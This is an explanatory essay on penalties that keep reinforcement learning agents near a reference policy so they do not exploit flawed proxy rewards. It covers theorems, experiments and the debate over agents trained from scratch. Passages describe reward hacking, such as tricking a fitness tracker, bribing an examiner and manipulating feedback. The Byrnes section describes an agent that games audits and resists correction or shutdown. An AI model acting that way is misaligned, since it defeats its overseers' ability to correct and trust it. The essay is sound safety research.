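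The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the true reward plus an error. Under the reference policy, the error averages zero and has variance 1 − r². Moving to another policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain. The rest must come from r times the true reward, so dividing it by r converts it into units of true reward.

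Suppose χ² is 4 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, error can account for at most 0.87 of that rise, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.70. With a correlation of 0.5, error could account for 1.73, more than the whole rise, and the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.46.

Following the bound means maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The reference policy itself has zero gain and zero penalty, so the exact optimum can't have a lower true reward than the reference. But it might not have a higher one. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where some policy beats the reference on both the proxy and the true reward, yet the bound never rises above zero.

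This is a real guarantee, and it depends on the penalty and the reward as well as the reference policy. But it only ensures a result no worse than the reference, which helps little if the reference does damage.

### Five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on five tasks, each with its own reference policy.

| Task | Reference policy | Flaw in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Clone of a standard formula for human driving | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys |
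| Blood glucose | Clone of an automatic insulin controller | Puts the cost of insulin before the patient's health |
| Pandemic | Clone of hand-written and real government strategies | Leaves out political costs |
| Chatbot | 1.4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example replies | Comes from a reward model with only 70 million parameters |
| Tomato gridworld | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered |

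In the chatbot task, an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The next table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action-level KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
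| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose task is the most informative because its reference policy imitates a machine. Without a penalty, the agent did about eight times as badly as that reference. Training in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks started from the reference policy, so a good starting point was not enough to prevent reward hacking. In the glucose task, the usual KL penalty prevented nearly all of the loss but did not improve on the reference. The χ² penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward. That improvement must have come from the proxy rather than the reference policy, so the proxy evidently contained useful information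 as long as the agent stayed where the proxy was reliable.

The gridworld is weaker evidence because its reference policy had already learned from the true reward, which designers normally don't have. The main task left was to remove that policy's random mistakes.

The results also depend on choosing the right coefficient, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it using the true reward. In the traffic task, an occupancy χ² coefficient of 0.00004 gave the −1.15 in the table. A quarter of that coefficient gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. None of the five references was random or deliberately bad, so the tests don't show how well the method works with a poor one.

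### Small changes in action, large changes in state

A KL penalty in its usual form compares how the agent and the reference policy act in each state the agent reaches. It doesn't account for whether the reference policy would have reached that state. In the glucose task, an agent can give slightly less insulin than the reference at every step and incur only a small penalty, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

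In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from comparing states as well as actions, rather than from changing the divergence. Applying KL to occupancy instead of actions raised the true reward from −73.4 to −48.9, and then switching from KL to χ² raised it only to −47.6. Switching to χ² while still comparing only actions gave −74.8. The gridworld needed both changes, since either one alone gave a true reward below 7.

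Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on average action-level divergence can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general. The result holds for KL, χ² and the whole family of related divergences, at any penalty strength. For any such penalty, they construct a task with a correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

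The construction has four states. Two exist only to make the proxy correlate with the true reward. The other two are a good state and a bad state, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. From the good state, the agent can stay or move permanently to the bad state. Suppose the task discounts future reward by 1% per step and the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step. A policy that leaves with probability 2% diverges from the reference by only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but it reduces that state's share of the discounted time spent in the good and bad states from a half to a third. As the horizon grows and the leaving probabilities shrink in proportion, the penalty per step approaches zero while the loss stays about the same.

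The counterexample works because it averages the divergence over steps. For an agent that starts in the good state, the discounted total is about 0.13 nats however long the horizon. The total KL divergence of the actions is at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. A KL budget for an agent's whole lifetime therefore also limits how far the agent can shift the states it visits.

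For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL penalty summed over tokens equals the divergence in occupancy, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two remain equal when models use tools or hold longer conversations, though Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ there. If the state includes the whole transcript, the tools' and users' responses have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel out. The two measures differ when designers care about something outside the transcript, such as a patient's glucose level or the contents of a database, which many different transcripts could produce.

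### Why χ² is stricter than KL

If a behaviour becomes a million times as common as under the reference, KL penalises each occurrence by the logarithm of that ratio, 13.8, while χ² penalises it by the ratio itself. In the earlier example, raising the score threshold from 10,000 to 1,000,000 made the already small KL divergence smaller but increased χ² from about a million to about 100 million. In general, the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ² standard deviations, so a small χ² rules out the large gains seen in catastrophic Goodhart, as long as the proxy's variance under the reference is finite.

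In the chatbot task, χ² raised the median reward only slightly more than KL did, but its results were more consistent across runs. Laidlaw and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained model's replies with the reference's. The trained model won about 52–54% of comparisons in all five χ² runs. With the best KL coefficient they found, it won only 12% in one of the five runs.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

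Many true rewards can have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent for the worst of them. They solve for that reward exactly, which gives a revised bound:

G ≥ r · G̃ − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − G̃² ).

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.70 to 0.77. The revised bound is never lower than the original, but both become positive at the same point. The revision therefore gives a better estimate of the gain but doesn't let us certify any more policies as safe.

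The correlation puts no limit on the true reward in states the reference policy never visits. In theory the agent never enters those states, because χ² would then be infinite. In practice, nobody can calculate χ² directly on a large task. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference's, and uses its output to estimate the ratio between their frequencies. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO agents still visited some states the reference never did, because the discriminator had too little training. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, however, the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar states under any policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may be unable to recognise rare ones.

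The gap between the theorem and the algorithm is wider in their results. A copy of the reference policy has a worst-case gain of zero, so the exact optimum can't fall below zero. But in all four tasks other than the chatbot, the policies they trained had negative worst-case gains at every assumed correlation from 0.1 to 0.9. In the glucose task, with an assumed correlation of 0.9, the worst case was −1.7 standard deviations for their method and −255 for ORPO. Their method did far better than ORPO, but it still doesn't guarantee a policy that matches the reference.

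Results on the true reward were mixed. ORPO did better in the traffic and tomato tasks, and the new method did better in the pandemic task, where ORPO ended below the reference (−12.84 against −12.01). The new method was also sensitive to the assumed correlation. In the glucose task, assuming a correlation of 0.8 gave a true reward of −33,300, while assuming 0.1 gave −169,300, far below the reference's −79,700. An assumption as cautious as 0.1 should have produced a result close to the reference, so the failure probably lies in the optimisation.

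To choose the correlation, Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval. This works for common errors but can miss rare ones. In the three-action example with a harmful C, the real correlation is 0.35, but a sample of 100 actions has a 37% chance of containing no C, in which case the measured correlation would be 1.

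### Preference data from somewhere else

In RLHF, where the reward is reliable depends on which replies people compared. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies users with different tastes and measures distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility RLHF achieves. It describes cases where distortion grows exponentially with how strongly people's choices respond to differences in utility.

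In these cases, the reference policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between replies a and b, so a KL cap of log 2, about 0.69 nats, lets the trained policy choose either one almost every time. Reply a is much better for users on average, but the comparisons come from a very different mix of replies, which makes b look better. RLHF therefore chooses b, and the policy stays within the KL cap.

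Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the preference data and the reference policy. They show that, for RLHF with clipped rewards and a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to B, a bound on the log-ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

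This is some of the clearest theoretical support for the objection, although it concerns average usefulness, not rare disasters. If two reference policies are equally human-like, the better choice is the one that produced the replies being compared. Developers can lose this match between the reference and the replies if they reuse comparisons of other models' replies, or if they reset the reference during training without collecting new comparisons.

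*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates this policy mismatch from a mismatch in prompts, where people use the trained model for different requests from those in the preference data. It also analyses clipping the log-ratio in the KL penalty. Clipping keeps the estimates stable, but it changes the objective, and extra data can't remove the resulting error. The change is largest for actions that the reference hardly ever takes, which are the ones it is most important to discourage. With a clip at 5 nats, for example, always taking a one-in-a-million action receives about the same penalty as always taking a one-in-148 action. ORPO also clips the discriminator's contribution for stability.

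### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

If staying near familiar behaviour protects an agent from a bad reward, it should help even when the reward is completely wrong. Experiments come close to testing this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries anything out during training. The algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assume a poor outcome for anything the recordings don't cover.

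In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did better than both the policy that had produced the data and a clone of it. In a task where a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, they also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this. Shin, Dragan and Brown had already noticed that offline agents could learn well from zero or random rewards, and Li and colleagues gave a fuller explanation.

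They illustrate it with a grid containing a key and some lava. Recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic agent looks for actions that the recordings cover for as long as possible, which leads it to the key whatever the rewards are. Recordings of the hopping robot likewise end when it falls. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards for this robot, they also removed the final step of the recordings that ended in a fall, so the data contained no example of falling.

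The recorded policy doesn't have to be good. The method worked on recordings of the hopping robot under a random policy, because the way each recording ended already showed whether the robot had fallen or stayed upright. As with the fence around the cliff, the safety information came from the people who decided what counted as failure.

A KL penalty towards the recorded policy couldn't have done this, because when the reward is zero everywhere, the optimal policy is the reference policy itself, including its falls. Pessimism discourages the agent from leaving the recorded region at any later time but lets it choose freely within that region. In that sense, this kind of penalty can add safety that the average behaviour in the data lacks.

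Li and colleagues prove that if the recordings contain only safe states and some policy can stay within those states, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will stay safe with high probability whatever the reward. To test this, they deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, though they still scored poorly on safety in tasks that involved moving in a circle.

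The effect disappeared when the data didn't favour good behaviour. In a running task where every recording lasted 1,000 steps, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than a clone. Recordings from a varied mix of policies also made the reward matter more, because they offered several ways to stay within the data, some of them poor. More varied data can therefore make an agent less robust to a wrong reward. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favours bad behaviour, even the correct reward may not produce good behaviour, and that relabelling the rewards won't easily remove a social prejudice from the data.

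### What has to match

The original claim should be amended to say that a penalty's safety depends on how well the reference policy, the reward and the environment fit together. The reference policy has to avoid serious harm in the environment where the agent will act, and the reward has to be accurate over the states the reference policy visits there. The penalty also has to detect harmful departures from the reference policy, which in many environments requires comparing the states reached as well as the actions taken.

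Human-likeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reference policy to work well. The cloned insulin controller worked well as a reference because its designers had tuned it for the simulated patients and the proxy was informative about its ordinary behaviour. If the patients responded differently to insulin, the same controller and proxy could become a poor match. A faithful imitation of people can likewise be a poor match for a reward model trained on very different replies.

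The penalty does add some safety of its own, since agents that started from a good policy but had no penalty still went on to exploit the proxy. It keeps the agent where the designers have some reason to trust the reward, but they have to establish separately that the reward can be trusted there.

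## What reference policy could an agent trained from scratch use?

An agent trained from scratch has no pretrained model to stay close to, so its designers have to choose or build a reference policy. The policies that people can check most thoroughly tend to lack the skills the agent is supposed to learn.

### What the reference policy has to do

Designers could rely on a reference policy if it met five requirements:

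- Harm is rare under it in the states the new agent will reach, which may not be the states the reference policy itself visits.
- Useful behaviour is much more common under it than harm.
- The reward is reliable for behaviour close to the reference policy's.
- In unfamiliar states it stays cautious, for example by stopping or asking for help.
- People can check all of this before training begins.

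The usual KL penalty averages over the situations the agent meets in training. Cohen and colleagues instead define their KL limit by the worst sequence of observations the agent could receive, so the limit holds whatever the agent observes. Even this stricter limit doesn't help where the reference policy behaves badly.

Harm must also be rare relative to useful behaviour. A reference policy that causes harm one time in a billion is useless if it does what the designers want one time in a trillion, because as the penalty is weakened, harm will become common before the useful behaviour does.

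### A robot clearing a table

Suppose a household robot has to clear the table after dinner. The useful plan is to carry the dishes to the dishwasher. The harmful plan is to sweep everything onto the floor, where a toddler is playing. The robot earns a reward of 1 if a camera shows that the table is clear, and a small bonus for speed raises the harmful plan's reward to 1.1. Anything else earns 0.

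Each attempt in the table is a single choice among whole plans, and the starting probabilities are assumptions. The third column of figures gives the KL divergence needed to make the useful plan 90% likely. The β column gives the coefficient at which the optimal policy would choose the useful plan 90% of the time if the harmful plan earned nothing. The last two columns show how often the optimal policy chooses the harmful plan at that β, first when that plan's reward is 1.1 and then when a worse error raises it to 1.5.

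| Reference policy | Useful plan before | Harmful plan before | Nats needed | β | Harm after (reward 1.1) | Harm after (reward 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always does nothing | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 24.5 | 0.034 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Engineered controller | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 12.1 | 0.062 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 370 |
| Clone of demonstrations | 30% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 74 |
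| Language model | 10% | 0.01% | 1.8 | 0.23 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 120 |
| Audited earlier policy | 5% | 1 in a million | 2.4 | 0.19 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 4,200 |

Write p_u and p_h for the starting probabilities of the useful and harmful plans, and δ for the harmful plan's extra reward. The odds of harm after training are

π(h)/π(u) = (p_h/p_u) · ( 9(1 − p_u)/p_u )^δ.

A rare skill makes both factors worse. It raises the ratio p_h/p_u, and it forces the designers to use a smaller β, which increases the effect of any error in the reward. The engineered controller is therefore the safest reference while the error is small, but the audited policy is safer once δ exceeds about 0.28.

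A bound on the divergence is much less reassuring on its own. If designers knew only that the divergence stayed within the figure in the table, the probability of the harmful plan could be as high as 46% with the engineered controller. With the three references listed after it, the probability could be as high as 18% to 25%, depending on the reference.

### Doing nothing

A KL penalty towards a policy that always does nothing would stop the agent from acting, so designers would have to mix in a small chance of other actions. The figures in the table are for a robot that chooses among high-level commands, such as "grasp" or "push", and a reference that gives each one a probability of one in a thousand. Carrying the dishes takes four particular commands in a row, and sweeping them off takes three. Every command adds 6.9 nats to the penalty, whatever it does, so the penalty favours short plans,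 and destructive plans are often shorter than careful ones.

Research on side effects uses inaction in a different way. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the state the agent has produced with the state inaction would have produced, and penalises the agent if other states have become harder to reach. A robot incurs almost no penalty for moving a plate, because it can move it back, but a larger one for breaking the plate, because it can't undo the damage.

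The choice of baseline, meaning the behavior an agent is compared with, affects the agent's incentives. In one example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would be broken by now. An agent compared with that baseline can shrink its measured effect by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing it with an agent that does nothing only at the current step removes this incentive.

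Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) also use a one-step baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their method penalises an action if it leaves the agent more or less able to pursue a set of other goals than doing nothing would. Both methods can penalise ordinary work only lightly, because they measure effects on the world instead of the probabilities of actions. But neither limits how much more likely an action can become, whereas a KL penalty does when it works.

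In some situations, doing nothing is dangerous. On a motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car that keeps its wheels straight at 30 metres per second drifts a metre sideways in about 1.5 seconds. If the car does nothing for one step at the last moment when steering can still prevent a crash, it loses most of its later options. By Krakovna and colleagues' measure, almost any lesser damage then looks harmless. By Turner and colleagues' measure, steering to safety counts as a large effect and incurs a penalty.

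A robot holding a pan of hot oil has the same problem, since "doing nothing" could mean letting go or standing still. Designers could specify a safe default for each situation, such as pulling over or putting the pan down, but they would then be writing a controller.

### An engineered controller

Engineers can often prove that a controller keeps speeds, forces and distances within set limits, provided their model of the machine and its surroundings is accurate. For a simple machine in a well-understood place, a controller is the easiest candidate to check. It doesn't have to act like a person, as the insulin controller in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments showed.

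Most controllers give one exact command in each situation, so designers have to add noise before they can use a KL penalty. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, shifting the average command by Δ adds Δ²/(2σ²) nats to the divergence per step. A shift of one standard deviation adds half a nat, or 100 nats over 200 steps. With little noise the agent can learn very little, and with a lot of noise it may break the limits that the engineers verified. The engineers could cut the noise off at those limits, so that any policy that exceeded them would have an infinite divergence, but clipping the robot's commands would enforce the same limits without any penalty.

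A proof also covers only the harms somebody specified. A limit on force protects the toddler from the robot's arm but not from broken glass. A controller built to carry one object at a time will rarely clear a whole table, which is why the example gives the useful plan a probability of one in a million.

A verified controller may be more useful as a fallback than as a reference. In a Simplex architecture, the learned policy acts until the machine nears the edge of the region from which the verified controller can still recover it. A monitor then switches control to the verified controller. The learned policy can try new skills inside the region without penalty, but the arrangement only prevents failures that the monitor can detect in time.

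### A clone of a few demonstrations

Demonstrations make the useful plan common from the start. They can also supply habits that nobody thought to put in the reward, as 30 minutes of human driving did for Cornelisse and colleagues. People can inspect every demonstration, which they can't do with text from the whole internet, but they will find it much harder to inspect how the network extends the demonstrations to new situations.

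Laplace's rule of succession gives the 0.1% in the example after about 1,000 harmless demonstrations of clearing the table. After 30 harmless demonstrations it gives 3%, and the trained robot would then choose the harmful plan in 11% of its attempts, even with the small reward error. A network might do much better than this rule by generalising from related movements, or it might do worse in a kitchen that looks very different from those in the recordings.

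A small dataset also leaves more situations unfamiliar. To illustrate how slowly simple novelties run out, Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their last month with one from their second month of life. Almost everything is new to a baby of that age. The same is roughly true of a policy cloned from a few hours of demonstrations, which may find even a pet under the table unfamiliar. The pessimistic imitator, which is not yet practical, would ask for help in such cases.

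### A language model as a prior over actions

A language model is trained on text about dishes, toddlers and broken glass, so it can rate actions that nobody has demonstrated to the robot. Hu and Sadigh (2023) use one as a reference in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. A person writes an instruction, and a program describes the current situation in words. The language model then gives a probability to each available action, and the agent learns from reward while staying close to those probabilities. In Hanabi, this led agents to adopt the conventions an instruction described, such as using colour hints to show a partner which cards to play. Agents given a different instruction learned a different convention, without new demonstrations.

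*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses language models to help agents learn from fewer samples. Neither paper tests whether the reference prevents rare, harmful actions when the reward favours them.

With a household robot, this method could produce an unsafe reference policy. The model works from a written description, and if the description omits the toddler, the model may give "clear the table quickly" a high probability. The probabilities must also sum to one over the actions the designers list, so if every listed action is dangerous, the reference assigns all its probability to dangerous actions. Adding "stop" and "ask someone" to the list would help, provided the model gives them high probability when they are appropriate.

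For a general-purpose robot, a language model probably meets the requirement for useful behaviour better than any other candidate. It is also the hardest to check, because its behaviour depends on the wording of the description and the commands, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible wordings.

### A chain of audited policies

Designers who want neither human data nor a hand-written controller could build the reference in stages. They would train a simple policy, perhaps in simulation, and test it. If it passed, it would become the reference for a policy with one more skill, which they would also test. Each new skill would start from a reference that already had the earlier ones, so its initial probability might be 5% instead of one in a trillion. Some language-model developers reset the reference in a similar way, but without a safety audit at each reset.

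The audits are essential because harm can compound from one round to the next. In the robot example, training against the audited policy makes the harmful plan about 30 times as common. If every round taught a new skill from a 5% success rate and repeated the same reward error, three rounds without audits would raise the harm rate from one in a million to one in 33,000, then one in 1,100, then about 3%. An audit of 100,000 attempts after the first round would have a 95% chance of catching at least one case. The designers could then correct the reward and go back to the last policy that passed. Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that going back is safer than continuing from the faulty policy.

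A robot that has just learned to open cupboards can reach knives and bleach, which no earlier test involved. The auditors therefore have to test the reference policy in the situations its successor will encounter, but they may not know what those are until they have trained the successor.

Another problem arises if the agent can tell that people are testing it and plan around the test. Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, discusses this in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Developers now train an agent, look at what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they dislike the result. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. But a sufficiently good planner with the wrong goal would treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle, and might behave well until they could no longer switch it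 off. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that using other AI systems to help with supervision is unlikely to help with the reinforcement learning agents he expects.

An audited chain therefore looks sound for a robot that can't understand an audit, but passing the audit is weaker evidence when the agent can understand it.

### Safe references and new skills

A reference policy may be safe partly because it never tries anything unusual, which is a serious drawback when designers want new skills. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that had a probability of about one in 10,000 under its model of human play. Suppose such a move raises the chance of winning by five percentage points compared with the move people nearly always play. With human play as the reference and a reward of 1 for winning, the new move becomes as likely as the usual one only when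 β falls to about 0.0054. In another task with the same β, an exploit that the reference chooses one time in a million needs only 0.075 more reward than normal behaviour to become equally likely.

Moves in Go can't harm anyone, so lowering β there is harmless. A household or laboratory robot can cause harm, and the more unusual the skill, the more certain its designers have to be that the reference policy avoids harm. Suppose they want the trained robot to choose the harmful plan less than once for every million times it chooses the useful one, and the reward error is 0.1. If the skill starts with a probability of 5%, the reference policy's harm rate has to be below about three in 100 million. If the skill starts at one in a million, the rate has to be below about two in ten trillion. Showing this by trial, with 95% confidence, would take about 100 million harmless attempts in the first case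 and 15 trillion in the second.

Designers can reduce the conflict by penalising departures in what happens to the household instead of in the robot's commands. The reference might specify how often things break and how hard the robot presses against people. A new way of carrying dishes would then add no divergence, as long as it left both unchanged. This resembles the side-effect penalties of Krakovna and Turner and has the same limitation, because the robot can cause any harm the designers forgot to measure without increasing the penalty. It may still be better than penalising every unfamiliar movement if the robot has only a few serious ways to hurt someone.

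### The debate over agents that learn from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI trained on human data is approaching a limit in fields such as mathematics and science. They expect the next agents to learn mostly from their own actions, over months or years, and to discover behaviours "radically different from human priors". A strong penalty for departing from human behaviour would discourage such discoveries.

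"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes directing agents that learn mainly from their own experience with rewards based on measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, instead of an expert's opinion of each action. A neural network would select and combine these measurements according to the user's goal. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network, so that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". Under this plan, if an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources.

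Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also see safety advantages. An agent that keeps learning can notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, and developers can correct a bad reward by trial and error, though this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Physical experiments also take time, which may slow self-improvement.

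Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind but thinks the plan for the reward fails. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the person who provides it. A network that chooses among many possible rewards doesn't help if a capable agent would exploit every one of them.

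Byrnes also argues that training a language model to predict human text makes it write the way people do. An agent that learns from reward can watch someone wait in a queue and learn that waiting leads to ice cream, but this does not make it want to wait its turn. Byrnes therefore treats the apparent kindness of current chatbots as some evidence about how they will behave, because they inherit it from human text, but would not extend this trust to an agent that had learned from reward alone.

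A KL penalty towards a policy trained to imitate humans would restore part of this inheritance, though neither text considers one. It would discourage the agent from coercing its user, since people rarely coerce those they are helping. But the penalty constrains behaviour, so it would not give the agent a reason to care about the user.

The long lifetimes that Silver and Sutton envisage make the penalty hard to set. Suppose a health assistant can earn up to 1 unit of reward a day for five years, or 1,825 units in all. β has to be at least about 180 to keep the optimal policy from making any course of action more than 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference. The optimal policy can then diverge from the reference by at most 10 nats over the five years, an average of 0.0055 nats a day. At β = 0.1, the bound is too loose to exclude anything. A penalty strong enough to guard against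 a single catastrophic plan therefore allows little learning over those years, unless the behaviour to be learned is already common under the reference.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about the reward, since nothing in Silver and Sutton's sketch prevents an agent from manipulating the feedback that is supposed to correct it. That doesn't establish that such agents will be as ruthless as Byrnes expects. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, and studies how the human brain produces social instincts in the hope of finding one. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes still expects such a system to lie, cheat and steal by default whenever doing so benefits it. In a comment on that essay, a reader gives the optimists' likely reply, that a system built by reinforcement learning on top of human imitation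 might keep human-like goals as it became more capable. That reply doesn't apply to an agent that never imitated anyone.

### Is it still trained from scratch?

Cornelisse and colleagues describe their driving policy as trained from scratch. Its parameters started at random, and the learning policy controlled every car during training so that it couldn't pick up human behaviour from the surrounding traffic. But their penalty, KL(τ‖π), trains the agent to predict the choices of a policy cloned from human driving in each situation the agent meets. With a large enough weight on the penalty, training would amount to indirect behavioural cloning. The agent was therefore trained from scratch if the term refers only to how its parameters were initialised, but not if it excludes the use of human data.

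Silver's London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, appears to intend the stricter meaning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April. Three of the new hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading players at StarCraft II.

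Its backers have said more. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe an agent with "No pre-training. No imitation" and no human data as a shortcut. They point out that removing human games from AlphaGo's training raised its rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* more mildly describes an AI that can "not just repeat patterns from human data". Sequoia's announcement does not explain how anyone would keep the agent safe.

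In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews chess, Go and speech recognition, and concludes that general methods using growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. His argument is about performance. The score is the only goal in Go, so a human reference has nothing else to protect. But a fixed human reference made agents stronger in Diplomacy, where they had to deal with people.

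A company that ruled out all human data could still use inaction, an engineered controller or an audited chain as its reference. Huang and Lin also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests simulation. Accidents there would injure nobody, and auditors could run millions of trials cheaply. But an agent in a simulation doesn't have to wait for physical experiments, so the natural brake that Silver and Sutton describe would be weaker. Auditors would also have to show that the agent behaves the same way in a real kitchen, which may contain something the simulator's designers left out.
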